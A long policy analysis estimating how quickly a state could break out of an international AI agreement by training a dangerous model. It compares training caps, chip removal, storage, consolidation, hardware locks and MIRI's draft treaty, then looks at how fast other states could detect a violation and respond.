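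If preparing data and methods takes 60 days and post-training takes 40, as in the previous section's invented figures, a breakout with a million chips lasts about 117 days, and the training run takes a seventh of that. With 10,000 chips, the breakout lasts 4.8 years, nearly all of it the training run. Under a cap, a state could also lawfully do much of the preparation before the breakout begins, which could shorten the million-chip breakout to as little as about 57 days.

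### Chip stocks, sites and run lengths in 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that, among American developers in December 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of computing power, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, 615,000. The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.25 to 2.2 million for OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so a government that wanted to take over those chips would also have to deal with the cloud companies.

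National stocks are larger still. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Applied to that count, those shares would be roughly 14 million and 2 million chips. World capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year Epoch AI measured. At that rate, if the count dates from the end of 2025 and the shares have held, the totals in late 2026 would be nearer 36 million and 5 million.

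The Chinese figure is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million more, so its stock was between 1.5 and 2.8 million. If all of those chips could work on one run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the smaller stock would need 11 days and the larger one 6. Under a cap, even an error this large in counting China's chips would change the length of the compute stage by less than a week.

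No state could use all of its chips for one run, because they are spread over many data centres, so the largest single sites are a better guide to breakout speed than total chip counts. Epoch AI ranks SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre and says Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of its capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts that site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies a little under 1.2 million for Colossus 2.

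| Chips used | H100-equivalents | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's, December 2025 | 1.74 million | 9 to 10 days |
| Colossus 2 | about 1.16 million | 14 days |
| All of SpaceXAI's, December 2025 | 615,000 | 27 days |
| Horinger, projected for early 2028 | 141,000 | 117 days |
| Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 | 204 days |

Huawei's chips may do worse than this in practice. Epoch AI bases its comparisons on rated speeds and cautions that Huawei's may not reflect real performance. If Horinger achieved 20% of its rated speed instead of 35%, the run would take almost a year.

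Commercial training runs last much longer than two weeks. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, probably in 2027, because beyond that developers would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. On this trend, a frontier run in late 2026 would take about seven months.

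These run lengths are a poor guide to how long a breakout would take. A company spreads a run over months because it has other uses for its chips and nobody is about to stop it. A state that wants to finish before other states react has reason to use more chips for less time. But the commercial figures show that nobody has much experience with runs on a million chips. A run of Grok 4's size that lasted five months would have used only about 110,000 H100s. Keeping a million chips synchronized would be harder, and they might achieve a smaller share of their peak performance. At 20%, they would need 29 days instead of 17, which is still short.

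### Why a lower cap does not lengthen the run

The length of the compute stage does not depend on the cap. If negotiators lower the cap from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, a state with a million chips still needs 17 days for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The cap enters the calculation only if the state goes on training its best lawful model and subtracts the FLOP already spent:

FLOP still needed = FLOP for the danger point − cap

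With a cap of 10^26, the state would already have done a fifth of the work, and a million chips would finish the rest in about 13 days. With a cap of 10^24, they would need 16.5 days. Even in this case, lowering the cap by a factor of 100 adds only about three days, or 33 days for a state with 100,000 chips. Cutting the number of chips by the same factor would make the run 100 times longer.

### What a lower cap does change

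A cap can limit the best lawful model, which is where a cheater would start. As the previous section explained, a better model speeds up research on the next one. But a cap applies to future runs, and many large models already exist. Epoch AI identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Unless an agreement also required those models to be deleted, a cheater would start from the same place under a cap of 10^24 as under a cap of 10^26. The level of the cap matters more above today's frontier, where a cap of 10^28 would allow much stronger lawful models than a cap of 10^27.

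Developers could also keep improving an old model by post-training it, so Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, including for models made before the agreement.

A low cap also restricts the legal research that could prepare a state for a breakout. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and that other labs show the same pattern. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer, said developers need these experiments to be sure of their methods before committing to a long and costly run.

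A cap limits the size of each experiment but not the number of experiments. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training, which came to about 870,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year. At 35% utilization, that is enough to complete 26 runs of 10^24 FLOP every day. Under such a cap, researchers could not test whether a method that works in a small run still works in a large one. A run of 10^24 FLOP is 1/500 the size of the example run, and a run of 10^26 FLOP is 1/5 the size.

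A state under a low cap would therefore run a greater risk that its first full-size attempt fails. The time lost to a failure again depends on the number of chips. A state with a million chips could fail twice and succeed on the third attempt after only 50 days of computing, while three attempts with 100,000 chips would take more than 16 months.

The lower the cap, the sooner an illegal run looks different from anything the agreement permits. The next table shows how long a single run could last before exceeding the cap.

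| Chips in one run | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.3 days | 33 days | 11 months |
| 100,000 | 8 hours | 3.3 days | 33 days |
| 1,000,000 | 48 minutes | 8 hours | 3.3 days |

Suppose a state starts the example run on 100,000 chips while inspectors are still present. Under a cap of 10^26, the run becomes illegal on day 33, with 132 days of computing left. Under a cap of 10^24, it becomes illegal after eight hours, and the other parties can have almost all 165 days to respond. With a million chips, the lower cap gives them only about three more days than the higher one. Lowering the cap from 10^24 to 10^22 would add no more than eight hours in either case.

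This extra warning depends on inspectors recognising that they are looking at a single run. A developer can save a half-trained model, stop, and resume later, so a long run can look like a series of short ones. Inspectors would have to check which weights each run started from. Koopmanschap and Barten list methods that could help, such as rerunning declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. If the state expels the inspectors and then starts the run, the expulsion is the warning and the level of the cap makes no difference.

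### Are the chips idle?

Most of the chips left in place under a training cap would still be in use before a breakout. In 2025, OpenAI used half of its computing power to serve about a billion users. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists three ways such companies use their chips: renting them out, supplying their own AI laboratories, and running products such as search and the systems that choose advertisements. Its data are not enough to tell which use is largest.

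New data centres for serving are large too. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests, and has no current plans to train on them. The example run would take about 103 days on that site if each chip matched an H100 in training, and almost seven months if each did half as much.

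A breakout would therefore take chips away from something else, and people might notice. If OpenAI's whole fleet switched to the example run, the run would finish in nine or ten days, but users would lose service within minutes. If only the research half switched, the run would take 19 days and users would see no change. A government could also take 100,000 chips, about 6% of the fleet, and finish in five and a half months. That is slow, but the missing capacity might look like routine maintenance or a busy period.

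The company's staff would be harder to deceive than its users. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protections for whistleblowers. How much these protections would help in a breakout depends on the country and on whether the staff think the run is wrong.

### Can chips built for serving train a model?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long it takes to convert a data centre from serving AI models to training them. Barnett and Scher list as an open question whether chips designed mainly for inference can train models well. The available evidence covers the chips and the networks separately.

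FLOP per second only partly determines how fast a state's chips could train a model. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that slow memory can keep a chip from using its full speed, and that large training runs depend on fast connections between chips. Memory and connections also affect how well chips serve trained models to users, and in November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of serving performance that accounts for both. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Chips have therefore been improving most in features that also help with training.

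Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers, if the chip supports them. A chip that is fast at 8-bit arithmetic but much slower at 16-bit would therefore count for more than it could deliver in a training run that needs 16-bit precision.

The network is probably the bigger obstacle. When a company serves users, each copy of the model runs on a fairly small group of chips, and the groups exchange little data. In pretraining, all the chips work on the same model and must repeatedly combine their results. A data centre built only for serving may have fast links within each group but slow ones between groups, so the operator would have to install and test new cables and switches. Epoch AI says newly delivered chips can take weeks or months to install and get running. Rewiring an existing hall is only part of that job, so a few months is a plausible upper limit.

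Post-training needs less conversion than pretraining, because running the model on practice tasks is close to ordinary serving. A state could pretrain on the chips that already do research and run the practice tasks on its serving chips.

The chips a developer already uses for research need no conversion, so the unknown time needed to switch serving chips to training often matters little. In OpenAI's case, the research half would finish the example run in 19 days, before the serving half was ready if conversion took 30 days. With a target ten times larger, the research half alone would need 190 days, and the whole fleet would need 95 days if the switch were instant. If the serving chips joined after 30 days, the run would take 110 days, so a month of conversion would delay it by only about two weeks. Switching time matters much more for a state whose large sites were all built for serving.

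### The limits in published proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Four specify limits, including *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, both from 2025. The other four focus on verification and don't specify numbers. The table separates what each proposal would forbid from what it would allow under a licence or monitoring.

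| Proposal | Training run forbidden above | Cluster speed forbidden above | Licence or monitoring required above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | No limit | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No limit | No limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP per second |
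| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP per second |

The proposed limits on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues would forbid a run a five-hundredth the size of Grok 4's, while Miotti and Aguirre would each allow one twice as large as Grok 4's, under licence. If the danger point were 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a state could reach it without exceeding the limit in either of the looser proposals, so breakout time would not apply. Those two proposals make sense only if the danger point is well above 10^27 FLOP or if the licensing authority would refuse the dangerous runs.

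The limits on cluster speed lengthen the compute stage because they restrict how many chips can work together. If each H100 performs 10^15 FLOP per second, Aguirre's limit allows a cluster of 100,000 H100s and Miotti's allows 10,000. A state that broke out with one such cluster would need 165 days for the example run under Aguirre's limit, or 4.5 years under Miotti's. Colossus 2 is more than ten times as fast as Aguirre's limit allows, so its owner would have to split it up. Horinger would fit under Aguirre's limit but not under Miotti's.

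Neither speed limit restricts how many clusters a state may have. A state with ten clusters of 100,000 chips could connect them, and the run would again take 17 days. The limit would then delay the state only by the time it takes to connect the clusters, or by the time lost to training across separate sites. If the clusters are close together, connecting them could be quick, so an agreement with a speed limit should also set a minimum distance between clusters.

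A cap could also lengthen breakout time if it were built into the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss hardware that enforces a FLOP limit, and chips that work only while they hold a valid licence. They concede that some of this hardware is not ready for use. A state would have to defeat such locks before it could start the run, and nobody knows how long that would take a government with good engineers. Chips already in data centres would also have to be replaced or modified to include the locks.

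### The case for leaving the chips alone

Caps let companies keep earning money from AI, including from chips they have already bought. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger alone at $6.4 billion, and says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. A government that joined a halt might have to compensate the owners or fight them in court, while one that joined a cap would mainly have to pass a law and admit inspectors.

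Leaving the chips in place makes a cap easier to agree on. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that verification methods which let permitted work continue would increase the political will for an agreement. If monitoring fails, their fallback is to cut power to the whole facility. That works if inspectors control the switch, but in a breakout the facility is on the cheating state's territory, so inspectors may lose that control. They also leave open how other states should respond after finding a violation.

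Al Ramiah and colleagues add that computation is easy to measure and that a limit on it takes effect before anyone has built a dangerous model. They prefer it to tests of what a finished model can do, because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. The European Union already uses a FLOP threshold, so governments have some experience with such thresholds. These are good reasons to use FLOP as the trigger for a rule. They apply equally to a halt, which also needs a rule about training runs, so they don't show that the chips should stay in place.

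Keeping the chips running has an economic advantage, but it complicates inspections, because finding out what the chips are computing may expose trade secrets or military work. If a halt has switched the chips off, inspectors only need to confirm that they stay off. Researchers have proposed ways to prove what a chip computed without revealing the data, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that developers still have to work out the details and reduce the cost.

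Chips left in place can also do safety research. In Gan's model, which uses illustrative numbers, safety research continues during a pause while capability research stops. A year of safety research at the normal rate, which takes 5% of a developer's computing power, cuts the later risk of catastrophe at every capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. The model also assumes that extra chips help less and less. Half of the normal progress would happen without dedicated chips, and four times as much computing power makes the research only 1.5 times as fast. On those assumptions, safety research is a reason to keep a small share of the chips running, but a weak reason to keep all of them running.

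## How much time is gained by removing, disabling or consolidating chips?

Under a halt, a state that breaks out has to undo what the agreement did to its chips before it can train on them, which may mean replacing, reinstalling or unlocking them, or taking them back from a guarded site. No state has ever done this, so analysts use commercial building projects to estimate how long it would take and fill the gaps with assumptions.

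The state in the earlier example has a million H100-equivalents and a danger point of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A training run that reaches the danger point takes 16.5 million chip-days, or about 17 days if all the chips are running.

### Removing chips

A state can remove chips by destroying them or sending them abroad, and other states will want to monitor either one. Scher and colleagues would let a state destroy chips only under international supervision. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, because otherwise a state could report 50,000 good chips as scrap and keep them.

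Chips sent abroad still work, so the destination matters. If a state shipped 990,000 chips to a rival that already had a million, it would cut the rival's compute stage almost in half. A country with no AI developers of its own would be a safer destination.

Removing chips gains little time until most of them are gone. Removing half of the million chips lengthens the run from 17 days to 33, while removing 99% lengthens it to 4.5 years and removing 99.9% to 45 years.

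Removal on this scale is expensive. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 990,000 of them would cost about $31 billion.

The 4.5-year estimate also holds only if the state cannot get new chips sooner. It might be able to buy them: at the 2025 price, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, which many governments could afford. An agreement that removes chips therefore has to control sales too, and smugglers can get round such controls. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, over roughly the first three years of US export controls. If a state with 10,000 chips left received smuggled ones at that average pace and put each to work on arrival, it would finish the run in seven to eight months. But the chips smuggled into China came from a world market that grew every year, and smugglers would find far fewer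 if production had stopped.

A state with its own chip factory could make replacements, but the first would take about six months. An advanced wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are printed, typically spends three to five months in production. Testing the chips and joining them to their memory takes another month or two. About 60 processors the size of the H100's fit on one wafer, so if half of them work, 100,000 chips need about 3,300 wafers. A factory that starts 20,000 wafers a month can start that many in five days. Memory could be harder to get than processors, because two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast kind that AI chips need.

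The state also needs a data centre. The company xAI says it set up its first 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, and added another 100,000 in 92 days. This was fast because xAI moved into an empty factory and brought in gas turbines for power. A developer that must construct a building and wait for a grid connection usually needs a year or more. If an agreement removes the chips but leaves the data centres standing, the Memphis figures are the better guide.

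A state with 10,000 chips left might take six months to make 100,000 new ones and then four to install them. If it trains on the old chips throughout, it finishes the run after about 14 months. Removing 99% of its chips therefore gains about a year if the state has a working chip factory.

### What halting production adds

An agreement can lengthen these 14 months by also stopping the chip factories. The gain depends on what happens to the factories. If they stand idle but intact, engineers would have to recalibrate the machines and restock chemicals before making any chips. A plausible guess is that this would take six months, which would bring the breakout time to a little under 20 months.

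Rebuilding a dismantled factory takes much longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. This took about three and a half years, even though TSMC is the most experienced manufacturer in the business and could buy any machine it wanted. If a state took as long and then needed ten months to make and install its chips, the 10,000 old chips would already have completed 96% of the run, so the new factory would hardly shorten the breakout.

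A state may also be unable to buy the machines. *AI Breakout Time*, the September 2026 proposal for a pause, notes that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. ASML makes about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and depends on the German company Carl Zeiss for the optics. The proposal argues that strict oversight of ASML, or a halt to its production, would immediately lock down the whole supply chain.

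Stopping ASML would cut off the supply of new machines, but those already in chip factories would keep working. China also makes AI chips with an older kind of lithography that doesn't need these machines, including the chips at Huawei's Horinger site. Stopping ASML would therefore do little to lengthen China's breakout time unless inspectors also shut down its existing factories.

Verifying a factory shutdown looks feasible. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technology for this as "high" readiness, meaning that no technical hurdles remain, because other states can watch a factory by satellite and monitor its electricity use. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make nearly all the processors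 for AI chips.

Barnett and colleagues also describe a halt that stops only the production of new AI chips. They think it could delay dangerous AI "by decades", possibly without any limit on existing chips, though they say its effect depends on how soon it starts. A delay that long requires a very high danger point. A state with two million chips, roughly China's stock, could do about 4.4 × 10^29 FLOP in 20 years, nearly 900 times as much as the largest publicly known run. If the danger point is below 4.4 × 10^29 FLOP and the chips keep working, the state would reach it in less than 20 years. The same chips would reach a danger point of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about eight days. A production halt on its own therefore adds time mainly for states that have few chips.

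The longest rebuilding time is the decade or more that Scher and colleagues suggest for a world without chips or a supply chain. This is a judgement that they do not break down into steps, and it assumes that almost no chips survive. In the example, 4,500 leftover chips would finish the run in ten years, so a state would have to give up more than 99.5% of its million chips before the rebuilding time determined its breakout time. Those 4,500 chips would fill only about 280 groups of 16, the largest group that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

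### Switching chips off or storing them

An agreement can disable chips but leave them in the country, most simply by having them switched off while inspectors watch. Scher and colleagues would require this wherever inspectors cannot establish what the chips are computing. The state would still have everything it needs for a breakout, but it would first have to expel the inspectors, restart the cooling and power, and replace failed parts. Assuming this takes a week, the run would finish 24 days after the state decides to break out.

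Storage takes longer to reverse. Workers remove the chips from the data centres, and inspectors seal them in a warehouse, as the IAEA did with Iran's surplus centrifuges. A seal shows that someone has opened a door but does not keep the door shut. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's experience with such monitoring, which involves more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities worldwide.

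To get the chips back, the state has to move them, install them, connect them and test them. It does not have to wait for the last chip before it starts training. If it installs chips at a steady rate and each one joins the run at once, then:

time to finish = √(2 × chip-days needed ÷ chips installed per day)

At xAI's Memphis pace of about 820 chips a day, the run would finish after about 200 days, with some 165,000 chips installed. Ten crews working in parallel at that pace would finish it in 64 days. The formula does not include the number of chips in the warehouse, so sealing two million chips gains no more time than sealing one million. An agreement could gain more time by dismantling the data centres, because the state would have to rebuild them before installing any chips.

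The square root also makes the estimate less sensitive to the danger point. If the state needs ten times as many FLOP, the time from storage roughly triples, from 200 days to 635, while the compute stage for a fixed number of chips takes ten times as long.

Storing chips also slows down the states that keep the agreement. If one country cheats by reinstalling its chips, another that wants to respond by restarting its own programme would first have to reinstall its chips too. In Gan's model, a slow restart shortens the leader's response window, and if that window is too short, the agreement fails even when the follower's window is long.

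### Slow links and hardware locks

Chips can also be disabled for training but left able to serve users. In a talk, Scher suggests slowing the links between groups of perhaps 64 chips, because pretraining needs those links to be fast and serving does not.

To reverse this, a state would have to rewire the data centre, which would probably take no more than a few months. The method also depends on researchers not learning to train well over slow links, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research on such distributed training.

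Hardware locks would limit the chips themselves, through the licences mentioned earlier or a switch that permanently disables a chip. Scher and colleagues mention both as additions to their treaty. Chinese and American officials could install switches in each other's data centres, or all new chips could need licences approved by several countries. If a country withdrew, the others would stop approving its licences and its chips would stop working.

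If such locks held against a government, they would give the benefit of removal without its economic cost. A state could use its chips every day but would have to replace them in a breakout. With a working chip factory and no usable chips, the example state would need about 15 months.

No one has shown that the locks would hold. Barnett and colleagues give hardware mechanisms their lowest grade for readiness, meaning that not even a working prototype exists. Scher says in his talk that current chips are not secure enough against a state that owns them. The treaty paper relies on estimates by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, who thought good solutions would take two to five years to develop and weaker ones only months. Manufacturers would then have to produce new chips with the locks, which might take four years, or refit existing ones, which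 Scher and colleagues hope would take one or two years.

The two-to-five-year estimate is for a state that tampers in secret and would face serious consequences if caught. A state that breaks out openly has accepted those consequences and can put its best engineers on the problem without hiding them. A lock that deters secret tampering may therefore add much less time in a breakout. A cautious analyst should assume that locks add no time until someone has tested them against a well-funded team with full access to the chips.

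### Consolidating chips at monitored sites

Consolidation means moving chips to a few sites where inspectors can watch them. If the sites are on the state's own soil, its soldiers or police could take one over in hours, and the run would still take 17 days.

Consolidation can make a breakout faster. If an agreement moved the million chips from ten distant data centres to one site and the state connected them, the run could take 17 days instead of 165. Negotiators can avoid this by keeping the monitored sites apart, or by limiting the links between groups of chips within each site.

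The advantage of consolidating chips is that other states would learn of a breakout sooner. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, each state would update its chip register at least every 90 days. If inspectors relied on the register alone, a state could divert chips just after an update and finish a 17-day run long before the next update. Inspectors who stay at the site would notice within a day if chips were removed or if they themselves were locked out.

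Other states could also shut down a few known sites more easily than hundreds of scattered ones. Scher and colleagues argue that a credible threat to do so would deter a breakout. They don't require the sites to be far from cities, partly because they think data centres can probably be shut down without much harm to people nearby. If a shutdown destroyed the chips, it would have the same effect as removing them, and the state would need a year or more to replace them.

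Guards from several countries could delay a takeover, but probably not for long if the state sends its army. Placing the chips abroad is a stronger measure. Scher and colleagues mention moving important infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew from the agreement. The owner could still use the chips over the internet for permitted work. In a breakout, it would have to seize them by force in another country or use the chips it had kept at home. With 10,000 chips at home and a working chip factory, it would need about 14 months.

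The time gained depends heavily on the host. A host that sides with the owner could let the owner train on the chips remotely, and a host that wanted its own AI programme could take over a million chips. An agreement could reduce both risks by dividing the chips among several hosts, so that none had enough for a quick training run.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher et al., November 2025) is one of the most detailed proposals for a halt. It combines a training cap with chip consolidation, and most of the chips would keep running.

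Training runs above 10^22 FLOP but below the cap of 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Developers would have to submit their code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list.

The consolidation rule covers any group of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. Each state would have 120 days to place all such groups in declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Scher's talk in August 2025 had set the threshold at eight. The published version explains that smaller groups are harder to find. Governments can easily locate a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000, but may struggle to find groups of fewer than 100.

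The 16-chip threshold also fits the training cap. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the same rate, the example run would take a thousand years. A single group below the threshold is therefore harmless unless someone connects hundreds of them.

Large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands, as long as inspectors could monitor them. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. The treaty would let companies keep running existing models and would encourage specialised AI for uses such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. Its technical body could also allow larger training runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars.

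The production controls would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China, which would jointly govern the treaty, could also limit the number of chips made each year, so that no state could build up the means for a quick breakout. Both would have to approve any export of chip-making machines to a member. States outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor machines.

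The draft therefore gives states very different breakout times. A country outside the treaty with no chips and no factories might need a decade or more. A member with a million chips would still need only 17 days for the compute stage, because its chips would already be running when it decided to break out.

With the same invented figures for preparation and post-training as before, the member's whole breakout would take 117 days. A state that could use only one site the size of Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, would need about ten months.

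The treaty's restrictions on research could add more time than its chip rules. They would stop developers from openly testing new training methods, and the cap would stop them from rehearsing at full scale. If preparation took a year instead of 60 days, the million-chip breakout would take about 14 months. But a state could prepare in secret, which would cut the breakout to 57 days, and Scher calls verifying a research ban one of the plan's big question marks.

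The draft would also be weakest at the start, because a state that began a 117-day breakout on the day the treaty took effect would finish three days before the deadline for consolidating its chips. Scher and colleagues mention a staged schedule that would help, in which states declare and centralise sites with more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days and sites with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. After 40 days, any site still outside the system would need at least 4.5 years to complete the example run on its own. But Scher and colleagues worry that staging would give states more opportunity to hide smaller stocks.

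A member that wanted to leave lawfully would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to send its large chip clusters and chip-making machines abroad or make them permanently unusable. A state that complied would then have a breakout time of years, but a state that intended to build a forbidden model would have little reason to wait out the year.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips or stopping production, but decided that the longer breakout time was not clearly worth losing all AI services. Instead, they rely on strong verification and on governments willing to enforce the treaty, if necessary by sabotage or military force. That is a reasonable trade if other states can detect a violation and act within about two months. If they need a year, the draft treaty would have to include one of its optional additions, such as sites in third countries.

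### The regimes compared

The times in this table are for a state that starts with a million chips and needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP. They exclude preparation and post-training. Where chips have been removed or sent abroad, the state keeps 10,000 of them.

| Regime | Compute stage | Reversal time | Fastest route | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap, chips in place | 17 days | None | Switch running data centres to training | FLOP needed to reach the danger point |
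| Chips switched off | 17 days | About a week (assumed) | Restart the same sites | Faults after a long shutdown |
| Chips stored under seal | 2 to 7 months, including reinstallation | Overlaps with the run | Reinstall chips and train as they arrive | How many crews can work at once |
| Slow links between groups | 17 days | Up to a few months | Rewire the data centres | Progress in training over slow links |
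| Hardware locks | 17 days | Unknown | Unlock the chips | Strength against a state that owns them |
| Consolidated on home soil | 17 days | Hours to days | Take over the sites | Whether other states act in time |
| Consolidated abroad | 4.5 years on the chips kept | About 10 months for 100,000 new chips | Make new chips: 14 months in all | Reliability of the host |
| 99% removed, factories running | 4.5 years on the chips left | About 10 months for 100,000 new chips | Smuggle chips: 7 to 8 months; make them: 14 months | Supply of smuggled chips and memory |
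| 99% removed, factories idle | 4.5 years on the chips left | About 16 months for 100,000 new chips | Restart a factory: just under 20 months | Time to restart a factory |
| 99% removed, factories dismantled | 4.5 years on the chips left | More than 4 years for new chips | Train on the chips left | FLOP needed to reach the danger point |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 17 days | None for running chips | Use declared data centres | Whether the research ban slows preparation |

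## How long does the breakout time need to be?

The breakout time is long enough if it exceeds the response time, so that other states can stop a breakout before it succeeds. Split into the four parts of a response, the test is:

breakout time > time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to act

Inspectors and instruments can shorten the time it takes to detect and confirm a violation. The time to decide and act depends on governments, and researchers on AI agreements have hardly studied it. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the moment of detection, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, leaves the choice of responses to future work. Arms control offers better evidence of how long governments take to respond.

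Syria began building a secret reactor in 2001, according to US intelligence. Israel obtained photographs of its interior around March 2007 and bombed the site that September. Detection took about six years, and confirming, deciding and acting took about six months. The IAEA concluded only in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor, so a government that relied on the agency for confirmation would have waited another four years.

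### Detecting a violation at a declared site

Scher and colleagues want continuous checks at every declared cluster, using inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. They also suggest that an inspection team should be able to get from an airport with scheduled international flights to any cluster within 12 hours. Resident inspectors are common outside AI. For example, the US nuclear regulator keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant.

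Monitoring a data centre from outside reveals much less. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of former missile factories for 13 years, weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles large enough to carry a missile. That worked because missiles had to leave by the gate, but a training run produces a file, so checking vehicles at a data centre would reveal little. Scher and colleagues think power, heat and network measurements from the perimeter would give some clues but not enough assurance.

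Even an inspector inside the hall cannot see what a server is computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check, called layers. Three are technical: security features that log what the chips do, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

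The sensors make possible what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The operator declares what its chips have been doing, and inspectors check samples of this work by rerunning them on computers that both sides trust. The inspectors then compare the total declared computation with the total that the power readings imply. If the declared total is lower, the chips have done work that the operator did not report.

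The less accurate the accounts are, the more computing a state could do unnoticed. If the accounts for a fleet of a million chips could be wrong by 5%, a state could divert the equivalent of 50,000 chips within the margin of error and finish the example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 11 months. With a 1% error, the run would take 4.5 years. These error rates are illustrative, since no one has tried compute accounting between rival states. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. They designed the six layers for projects that use thousands of chips over several months, and a breakout on a million chips would finish much sooner.

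The layers that depend on people need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. If each person who knew about a forbidden run had a 1% chance per year of reporting it, a secret project with 100 people would have a 63% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 1,000 people would almost certainly be exposed. If the run lasted only 17 days, the chances would be about 5% with 100 people and 37% with 1,000. A state would also choose loyal staff, so the real chances might be lower.

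### Confirming it

Inspectors can confirm a violation quickly when they have access and the rule is a numerical limit. On 1 July 2019, the IAEA verified that Iran had exceeded the 300 kg limit on enriched uranium, the same day Iran announced it.

Without access for inspectors, an accusation that a country has broken a treaty can stay unresolved for decades. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating it, and Russia accuses the United States. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives one example of an admission. In 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect, the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had kept up a biological weapons programme.

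A FLOP limit is also a number, so inspectors with good records could confirm a violation fairly quickly. Confirming that a model has reached the danger point would be much harder. MIRI wrote in March 2026 that AI capabilities are growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. It also warned that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, so inspectors might not be able to trust tests the state runs on its own machines.

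An agreement can save time by settling in advance what counts as proof. Baker and colleagues suggest that when a state refuses to cooperate, other states could presume a violation, as nuclear inspectors do, or the agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. Inspectors would then not need to find the forbidden run.

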